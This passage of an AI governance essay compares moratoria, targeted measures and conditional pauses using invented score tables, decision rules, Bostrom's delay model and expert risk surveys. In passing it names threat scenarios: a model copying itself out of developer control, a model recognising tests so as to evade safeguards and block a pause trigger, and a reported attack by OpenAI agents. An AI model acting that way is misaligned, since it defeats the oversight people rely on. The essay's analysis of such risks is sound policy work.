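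If probabilities are assigned in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 286 ways to divide them among the four futures in the small table. Targeted measures have the highest expected value in 176 of these, the moratorium in 97 and continuing in 10, with three ties. These counts mean little, because there is no reason to treat the 286 cases as equally likely. The thresholds are more informative. The moratorium never wins when C has 10 per cent or less and always wins when C has 50 per cent or more. Continuing wins only when A has at least 70 per cent and B has none.

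The next step is to revise the policies where they do worst. The moratorium scores lowest in D, so its designers might add a clause that ends it once a rival comes too close. Suppose this raises its score in D from 25 to 50 but lowers its score in C from 80 to 65, because the pause might end before researchers have finished. The revised moratorium scores 70, 75, 65 and 50. Its worst score is 50 and its largest regret is 30, so it beats all three original policies under both maximin and minimax regret. With equal weights, it averages 65, still slightly less than targeted measures.

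These new scores are as invented as the old ones, and if two countries pause together under an exit clause, each may suspect the other of looking for an excuse to leave. But the exercise lets opponents try to design a workable clause without first agreeing on how likely D is. Lempert (2021) calls this approach "Agree on Decisions", in contrast to "Predict then Act".

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision-making for frontier AI. He argues that basing policy on a forecast tends to lead either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when events turn out differently. He also suggests scenarios that companies' current safety policies omit, such as one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. He wants a public authority to collect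 such scenarios and have companies and government agencies file their planned responses.

Mengesha bases the case for making the responses visible partly on experiments on climate cooperation. When players did not know the threshold for a catastrophe, they stopped contributing, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. If frontier AI developers behave the same way, uncertainty about the danger makes a joint pause less likely, even among those who want one.

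People who look for a policy that works in many futures don't always choose a slowdown. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States neither to race to win advanced AI nor to restrict the pace of its development. They would prioritize avoiding strategic disaster however the technology develops and keeping as many options open as possible. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of the technology itself would object that there may be no options left once that happens.

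Robust decision-making also has limits. Somebody still has to choose the ranges, the definition of failure and the model that connects policies with results. If the model leaves out an important danger, running it more times won't reveal the omission. The method also shows trade-offs without ranking the policies, so a government may still need one of the other rules to choose between them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers write down every simplification they rely on and explain why it is true enough for the decision. A single row for "moratorium" would probably fail this test, because the result of a pause depends heavily on whether companies use the time for safety research.

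## How do combinations of measures perform across possible futures?

A government can adopt a portfolio, which is a set of measures it judges by their joint result, instead of choosing a single policy. One such portfolio combines targeted measures with a conditional pause, which governments or companies agree on in advance and start only if a stated signal appears. To prepare for the pause, officials would pass the law, register the chips and train the inspectors now, while companies kept developing new models.

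### A fourth row in the table

The next table adds this portfolio to the three policies from the earlier comparison. Its scores are as invented as the others.

| Policy | A: benign | B: treatable danger | C: loss of control | D: rival takes the lead | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 52.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Targeted measures | 95 | 85 | 30 | 60 | 67.5 | 30 | 50 |
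| Moratorium | 70 | 75 | 80 | 25 | 62.5 | 25 | 35 |
| Targeted measures and conditional pause | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The portfolio scores 5 points lower than targeted measures alone in A and B, because the preparations cost money and companies have to accept inspections. It loses 10 points in D, where any time spent on a pause helps the rival. In C it does much better than targeted measures but worse than an immediate moratorium, because the models are already more dangerous by the time the signal appears.

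The portfolio has the highest average score, the highest worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret across the four futures, although it is not the best policy in any one of them. Expected value with equal weights, maximin and minimax regret therefore all select it, whereas without the portfolio these rules did not all select the same policy.

### If the pause does not start in time

The portfolio scores 60 in C only if the trigger works. If testers miss the signal, or officials see it and do nothing, the score would fall to 30, the same as for targeted measures alone. In every other future, the portfolio would do worse than targeted measures alone, because the government would still have paid for the preparations.

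Adding a conditional pause to targeted measures lowers the score by 5 points in A, 5 in B and 10 in D, but raises it by 30 in C if the trigger works. If all four futures are equally likely and the trigger works with probability q, the combination averages 62.5 + 7.5q points. Targeted measures alone average 67.5, so adding the pause improves the average only if q is above 2/3.

People who consider C more likely can accept a less reliable trigger, but they also have more reason to want an immediate moratorium. The next table shows when the portfolio has the highest expected value of the four policies, assuming the probability not assigned to C is split equally among A, B and D.

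| How often the trigger works | Probability of C at which the portfolio is best |
|---|---|
| Always | 18 to 45 per cent |
| Four times in five | 22 to 39 per cent |
| Two times in three | 25 to 36 per cent |
| Half the time | 31 to 32 per cent |
| Two times in five | None |

Targeted measures alone do better below each range, and the moratorium does better above it. The portfolio is therefore a good compromise only if the trigger is reliable. If it is unreliable, people who fear C should want to stop now, and everyone else should avoid the burden of preparing.

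An unreliable trigger counts more heavily against the portfolio under the cautious rules. If we add "C with a failed trigger" as a separate future, the portfolio's worst score is 30 and its largest regret is 50. The portfolio then only ties with targeted measures under maximin, and the moratorium is again the best choice under minimax regret.

False alarms could also lower the portfolio's average score. Suppose a needless pause reduced its scores in A, B and D to those of the moratorium. If false alarms then occurred in more than one case in five, targeted measures alone would have the higher average, even if the trigger never missed a real danger.

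Nobody knows whether a real trigger would work two times in three. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. AI models have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. However, governments had not promised to act at those milestones, so this history is weaker evidence about a pause written into law.

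### Measures that strengthen or replace each other

Two measures strengthen each other when they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Monitoring and a pause are an example. Suppose a pause that held would add 30 points in C, but without monitoring it would hold only one time in five, so it would add 6 points on average. Suppose also that monitoring without a pause would add 2 points. If monitoring makes the pause hold four times in five, the two together add 26 points on average, while their separate effects sum to 8.

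Monitoring can also make a full pause unnecessary. IFP expects that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With better technology, inspectors could check what a data centre was computing without seeing a company's secrets, for instance by measuring its power use or rerunning a small sample of its work. Countries could then ban the most dangerous research and allow the rest. Without such technology, IFP warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology.

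Restrictions on chips and on distillation strengthen each other too. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is much smaller than the one it learns from, so Chinese developers with too few chips to train large models gain less from copying American ones. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and estimates that, in the best case, the two kinds of restriction together could extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would also let the United States pause for longer by itself.

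Other measures partly replace each other. Suppose classifiers stop 75 per cent of attempts to build a biological weapon with AI, and customer screening by companies that make DNA to order would stop 60 per cent on its own. If the two fail independently, together they stop 90 per cent, so screening adds only 15 percentage points once the classifiers are in place. Screening is still useful as a backup, because it works against someone who has stolen a model and removed its safeguards.

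Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disasters, can partly replace a pause. IFP argues that with stronger defences, AI would have to become more dangerous before pacing was necessary. For example, if companies and public services could repair newly discovered security flaws quickly, the US government might not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos.

Giving defenders early access to new models works better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get it. Biological defense takes longer because it requires factories, vaccines and clean air in buildings, while an attacker mostly needs information. Limits on models may therefore be necessary in biology to give defenders time.

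The time gained by restricting American models only helps if defenders use it. In August 2026 IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. Restricting American models would have done little to protect against Chinese ones if nobody had made repairs in that time.

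### Measures that get in each other's way

Some measures against one danger make another worse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models spread power among more people and help defenders, but they could also make an uncontrollable AI harder to contain. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes it easier for governments to supervise but concentrates power. A compromise between the two could therefore leave a country poorly protected against both dangers.

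Measures can also compete for political support. Companies that would accept safety tests may fight them if they see them as a first step towards a pause, and legislators who spend a year on a moratorium have less time for narrower rules. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that a 2024 California safety bill united companies protecting their interests and scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments.

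California's later experience is more encouraging. The governor vetoed that bill, but a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety frameworks. The fight over the first bill evidently did not prevent a narrower one from passing, and may even have made it look moderate. But neither bill was a moratorium, and a demand to stop all frontier development could provoke stronger resistance.

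Narrow rules might also make people less willing to support a broad one, such as a pause. IFP supports early preparation partly because it fears that a frightened public would otherwise demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Someone who wants a pause could take this as a warning about narrow rules.

Preparing a pause could cancel the portfolio's advantage if it weakened political support for targeted measures even modestly. If this lowered the portfolio's score in B from 80 to 70, its average would fall to 67.5, the same as for targeted measures alone, and a larger drop would make the portfolio the worse option.

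### One cause, many failures

A government worried that its trigger for a pause is unreliable might add a second, so that either one can start the pause. As with safeguards, the second trigger helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

| Number of triggers | Chance that at least one works if failures are independent | If half of each trigger's failures have one shared cause | If all failures are shared |
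|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 89 per cent | 80 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 3 | 96 per cent | 83 per cent | 67 per cent |

In the middle column, the shared cause disables every trigger in one case out of six. Adding triggers could not raise the chance of success above 83.3 per cent, so a government would do better to remove the shared cause than to add a fourth trigger.

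Testing is the obvious shared point of failure in this portfolio. Companies use tests of their models to decide which safeguards they need, and officials might use the same tests to decide when to pause. A model that recognises the tests could get past the targeted measures and also keep the pause from starting. This would happen in future C, the one the government prepared the pause for. A second trigger based on incident reports or intelligence would add more protection than another test of the same kind.

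Companies' promises can also fail together. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. If several companies have such a clause, one careless developer can release them all from their promises. He also notes that each company trigger covers only one kind of hazard, so the triggers could miss a cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

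Narayanan and Kapoor worry about too many customers depending on the same model. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit every application built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A moratorium that left only a few approved models in use could increase this danger unless regulators kept several independent models available.

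Measures can also fail together because they depend on the same political will. An administration that doesn't enforce its rules on model testing will probably not start a pause when the tests go badly. Adding more measures under the same officials does little to reduce this risk, but giving some of the powers to courts, other agencies or other countries might help.

### How published comparisons were made

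The published comparisons rely on their authors' judgment, and none calculates how the same set of policies would perform across the same set of futures. The most favourable to a moratorium is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, who warned of an indefinite pause) and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from smarter-than-human AI.

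| Work | Futures considered | How the authors assessed performance | Was a moratorium an option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Four political responses to advanced AI | Ratings of low, mid or high on four risks | Yes, and they prefer it |
| Sarma and colleagues | Transformative AI arrives by 2030, by 2050 or through a new kind of technology | Judgment about which investments are useful in all three | No |
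| IFP | Automated AI research brings serious risks, or it doesn't | Judgment against five criteria | No general pause, but shifting resources away from the riskiest research once it passes a threshold |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is a normal technology, or a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence | Judgment about which measures are useful in both | No, though they consider and reject limiting who can have powerful AI |

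Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios. The one they favour begins with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and later leads to a global halt that might last decades. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, private companies remain largely free to develop AI, much as they are today. In the fourth, great powers hold back AI progress by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

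| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

On these ratings the halt dominates every alternative, so anyone who accepts the table and cares only about these four risks can choose it without a decision rule. But each response combines a policy with a future, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a country tried to arrange a halt and failed. The ratings also leave out difficulty of implementation and slower benefits, which Barnett and Scher list as drawbacks. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes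 soon, and a reader who doubts that would rate light regulation more favorably.

Their Off Switch is easier for others to accept than the halt. A government could build it without stopping anything, and they argue that it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. It resembles the conditional pause in the fourth row, but it provides the means to stop without setting in advance the signal that would trigger a stop. They admit that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and count on careful design and enforcement by many countries to reduce this risk.

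### Low-regret measures

IFP looks for measures that a government can take without first deciding whether automated research is dangerous. It wants them to:

- apply only to AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or be useful anyway, if the feared risks don't appear;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
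- avoid creating regulatory powers that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP finds 23 measures it thinks meet these criteria. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that officials can assess models themselves. Another is $80 million a year for a system that detects new pathogens in wastewater and samples from travellers. Even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon, the system could still warn of a natural epidemic.

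Sarma and colleagues consider a different set of futures and recommend similar measures. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, they recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI, ways to track its progress and forums for international coordination. They think strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if transformative AI arrives soon.

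They also consider the popular argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Preparing too much has costs that are easy to overlook, such as compliance work that small companies can't afford and research that nobody ever starts. Anyone can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a large enough disaster. But they acknowledge that many of the investments on their own list will not be ready in time if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

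The term "low-regret" can also be misleading. In everyday use, it describes a measure that loses little if it turns out to be unnecessary, but such a measure can still have a large regret in the decision theorist's sense. Targeted measures lose only 5 points in the benign future, but their regret in C is 50. Preparations that lose little when they aren't needed have the same problem if a government makes them and then never acts.

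IFP leaves that possibility open. It wants officials to write guidelines for shifting companies' chips and staff away from dangerous research but does not ask anyone to commit to following them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. The report therefore supports preparing the fourth policy in the table but barely addresses whether that policy's trigger would work.

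A government would also be more likely to regret some of the 23 measures than others. IFP wants more electricity and faster construction of data centres to protect the American lead. That would help in D, where a rival is close, but in C it could leave companies with more chips for a jump in capability after a pause. A government could reduce this conflict by making the new data centres easy to inspect, and IFP recommends building one as a pilot.

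Barnett and Scher disagree with IFP about a halt, but both sides want much better ways to check how others use their chips. Barnett and Scher want them to make a halt enforceable, and IFP wants them to make narrower limits possible. Governments could fund the research without deciding who is right. *Radical Optionality* makes a broader case for building such capacity now, assuming that transformative AI might arrive within ten years and that governments will have to oversee it in any case. Its case is less persuasive to someone who rejects either assumption.

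### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, and to remain under human control. They don't ask policymakers to bet on this. Instead they divide resilience measures into four groups, of which three should help in either future:

- protecting democracy more broadly, for example through a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency and expertise in government;
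- preparing direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and its supervision more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators.

The last group of measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. A government that learned too late that it was in future C would already have given up one of its options, so this group, unlike the first three, is a bet on the future they expect.

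Narayanan and Kapoor place most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for suspicious patterns across many messages. They think such defences would also limit the harm from a misaligned AI. Barnett and Scher are much more pessimistic about defence, because they consider biological weapons easier to build than to stop and expect a superintelligence to outmatch people. So resilience can replace much of a pause in B, but whether it could in C depends on how capable an uncontrolled AI would be.

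*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues for resilience over sweeping restrictions. According to Downes, who quotes the essay but disagrees with its argument, extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for them, and bypass normal government processes.

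A legislature could avoid the last objection by debating and voting on a conditional pause in advance. It could also meet the first objection by letting the pause start only after AI had done real damage. But if the first serious failure might kill millions of people, waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the pause.

The essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and Mengesha explains why companies also spend too little on it. A company that delays a product or keeps emergency staff on standby pays the full cost, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. He suggests giving companies that file good emergency plans easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised.

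## How would knowing the default outcome change the choice?

Governments combine measures partly because they don't know what they are preparing for. If officials could find out how frontier AI would turn out under existing policies, they might not need to combine them. They could learn whether this default outcome is bad, what makes it bad, or whether more time would help. Learning only that it is bad might not be enough to decide whether to pause, even if they were certain of disaster.

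### What each answer is worth

The value of information is how much it improves the expected result. To calculate it, one finds the best policy for each possible answer, averages the results, and subtracts the expected result of choosing without the information.

In the invented table of three policies, the four futures are a benign default (A), a treatable danger (B), a loss of control that more time would prevent (C) and a rival who takes the lead (D). If all four are equally likely, a government without further information does best with targeted measures, which average 67.5 points. A government that knew the future would continue as now in A, adopt targeted measures in B and D, and pause in C. It would average 81.25 points, so full knowledge is worth 13.75 points.

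Learning only whether the default is benign, and not the cause if it isn't, is worth much less. If the default is benign, the government continues as now and scores 100. If it isn't, B, C and D remain equally likely, and the best of the three policies is a moratorium, which averages 60. The overall average is (100 + 3 × 60) / 4, or 70, a gain of 2.5 points.

| What the government learns | Average score | Gain |
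|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 | 0 |
| Whether the danger is treatable | 67.5 | 0 |
| Whether the default is benign | 70 | 2.5 |
| Whether a rival would take the lead | 71.25 | 3.75 |
| Whether there will be a loss of control that time would prevent | 80 | 12.5 |
| Exactly which future will occur | 81.25 | 13.75 |

Learning whether the danger is treatable would not change the choice, because targeted measures have the highest average score either way. Learning whether C is true would help almost as much as full knowledge, because C is the only future in which a moratorium is the best of the three policies. With these scores, a government that could answer only one question should find out whether a pause would prevent a loss of control.

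Learning whether C is true helps undecided people most. Someone who puts C at 5 per cent and splits the rest equally gains 2.5 points, and someone who puts it at 80 per cent gains 4.7. At the break-even point of about 32 per cent, the gain is 15.9 points.

Knowing the default outcome is less valuable when the government has a good compromise available. If it can also combine targeted measures with a conditional pause, full knowledge of the default outcome is worth 11.25 points instead of 13.75.

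### Four kinds of default

A benign default, meaning one with no catastrophe to prevent, favours continuing as now. A government might still want rules against fraud or discrimination.

If officials know why the default outcome is bad, they can choose a response that fits the cause, such as classifiers and DNA screening for biological misuse. If the danger comes from open models that people have already downloaded, halting training would do little. A known cause can still justify a pause when the remedy takes time, for example if vaccine factories need two years and the dangerous model is one year away. Officials would know to end such a pause once the remedy was ready.

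Officials might instead know that the default outcome is bad without knowing why. In the example, B, C and D are then equally likely, and the moratorium averages 60 points against 58.3 for targeted measures. Knowing the outcome is bad therefore changes the choice, but only by a small margin. Learning the cause as well would raise the average to 75, so looking for it would be one of the best uses of a pause. General measures, such as better security, would help in the meantime.

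Finally, the default outcome might be bad and delay might do nothing to improve it, as when safety research achieves nothing in Gan's model. A temporary pause would then only postpone the catastrophe. That would still have some value, because billions of people would live a little longer, but they would face the same decision when the pause ended. They could give up the technology for good, build a different kind of AI, or accept the risk for its benefits. Many people would give the technology up if the chance of catastrophe were 90 per cent and go ahead if it were 1 per cent, and they would have little reason to wait in either case.

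### Why a high probability of doom does not settle it

People who worry about AI often compare their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. The next table uses the same invented scores for someone who gives a 90 per cent probability to a bad default and 10 per cent to the benign future.

| Future that has the 90 per cent | Targeted measures | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| B: treatable danger | 86 | 74.5 |
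| C: loss of control that time would prevent | 36.5 | 79 |
| D: rival takes the lead | 63.5 | 29.5 |

Three people with the same p(doom) of 90 per cent could therefore disagree about a moratorium. They would agree that continuing as now is not the best policy, since targeted measures do better in all three rows. A high probability of doom is a strong reason to act, but the choice of policy depends on how much each one would lower that probability.

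Sarma and colleagues point out that if a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance, a decision-maker still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would differ under different investment or diplomatic choices. They also note that two people who accept the same forecast can choose differently because their values or tolerance for risk differ.

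In an example from Gan, the level of risk makes no difference to whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety research. In his baseline, capability research should give up some if customers would receive less than 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 or 25 per cent. It depends on how much delay a cut in capability research causes, how much extra safety compute achieves, and how customers value their services.

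### Bostrom's best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing.

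In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400 figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. An immediate launch then gives people a longer expected life than no launch if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

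This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting for the first year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes during that year, but an immediate launch would probably have killed half of them anyway, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points. The benefit of each further year shrinks as the risk falls. After 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent, the gain from waiting longer no longer exceeds the loss.

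If the risk halves every year instead, the best delay is only 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3 per cent. The next table lists more of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20 per cent | Starting risk 50 per cent | Starting risk 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1 per cent | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
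| 10 per cent | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longer when the starting risk is higher, provided that research makes enough progress. Long delays are best when progress is slow but real. If research makes no progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once even at a risk of 80 per cent, but never to launch at 99 per cent.

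Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately when people value all future years equally, but to wait 29 years when they discount the future by 3 per cent a year. With the same discount rate, launching immediately is best again if life after the launch would be twice as good.

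The calculation also leaves out rivals. In Gan's main example, safety research lowers later hazard by about 64 per cent a year. If the risk of a launch started at 75 per cent and fell that fast, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 3.4 years. A country with a rival one year behind could not wait that long alone.

In a more detailed version of his model, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished AI. He therefore favours moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Gan's main results favour an early pause instead. They differ largely because Gan assumes that advanced models are already dangerous while a company uses them, whereas Bostrom's model puts the danger from AI mainly at the launch. A late pause is attractive only if you trust the developer to contain the finished AI while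 researchers study it.

Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its AI is and learns from repeated tests. The best plan is then a rule for responding to what the tests show, instead of a fixed launch date. He warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are able and willing to act on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he thought this view was worth working out separately as one part of a more complicated ethics, but that it was not the view he would endorse all things considered.

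Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Suppose other disasters carry the 0.1 per cent yearly hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner used as an illustration, and a successful launch would end that hazard. If the risk of the launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with Bostrom's 9.4. Even so, this person would not wait for the risk to reach zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs similar dangers and finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

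Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people don't think about their lives in this way. He expects that if they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would reject the question rather than answer 20 or even 1 per cent. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

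Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion by saying that one can analyse a patient's options to inform the decision without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable reply about consent, but it doesn't show that years of life are the right measure of what people want. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since people who care about their grandchildren have a reason to wait and people who care about their grandparents have a reason to hurry.

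One participant argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on faint hopes of immortality. Another defended the focus on living people, noting that birth rates are falling and that people in one study did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But people can have fewer children and still want humanity to continue.

These objections are good reasons not to use Bostrom's delays as policy. They are weaker objections to his finding that the best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses, since this also holds for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

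### What experts estimate

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such risks since 2016. In December 2024 it surveyed people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and released the results in September 2026. In one question, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

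Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions adopted the perspective of people who already feared an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey reached its final question. This makes bias from people dropping out unlikely, but it doesn't rule out bias from the absence of people who, like Dietterich, never started.

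Wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098.

More estimates appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Hinton said 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but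 saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

| Who estimated, and when | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | No end date | Median 10 per cent |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, such as a million deaths | By 2030, with no new measures | About 17 per cent |
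| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | During an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75 per cent |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | More than 10 per cent |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10 per cent "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Very soon | "Meaningful risk" |

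Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the survey median, despite the similar numbers, because it covers only extinction and only ten years. The 75 per cent applies only if developers go through the takeoff period at full speed, so someone who considers such a takeoff unlikely could accept that figure and still give a low overall risk.

Other researchers doubt that such numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says scientific claims must be falsifiable, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, points out that an AI would have to do far more than design a deadly virus. Making one takes many steps in the right order, and a single mistake can ruin the result. This is a reason to think one route to extinction is less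 likely, but it does not address a loss of control by other means.

The Delphi panel and the AI Futures Project also estimated the risk with stronger safety measures, which makes their figures more useful for choosing a policy than the other estimates in the table, which are each for a single course of events. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. To compare policies, one would also need to know how much those researchers expected a slowdown to lower the risk.

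### Why the default is hard to define

Forecasters take into account the policies they expect, so their forecast of what will happen can differ from their forecast of the default outcome. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 30 per cent without new policies and 5 per cent with strict ones, and thinks governments are 80 per cent likely to adopt the strict ones. Her overall forecast is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 per cent. Another expert also says 10 per cent, but thinks policy makes no difference. The first expert's views strongly support strict policies and the second's count against them, but a survey of overall risk alone would record the same answer for both.

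Officials could mistake the first expert's 10 per cent for the risk without new policies, decide that it is low enough to do nothing, and so face a risk of 30 per cent.

Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Suppose the government will adopt strict policies only if experts announce a risk of at least 20 per cent. If they announce 30 per cent, the government acts and the risk falls to 5 per cent. If they announce 5 per cent, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 30 per cent. Any single number they publish will therefore be wrong.

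In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's statement, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for slower development, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Whatever the cause, these shifts could change a forecaster's estimate of the default outcome between the beginning and end of the month, even if the forecaster had learned nothing new about the technology.

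The philosopher Toby Ord expects the politics to change further. People now have to imagine why advanced AI could be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see the reasons in existing models. He therefore considers an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence more plausible than most people do (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Including such an agreement in the default makes the default seem safer, so two people with the same view of the technology can still disagree about how safe the default is.

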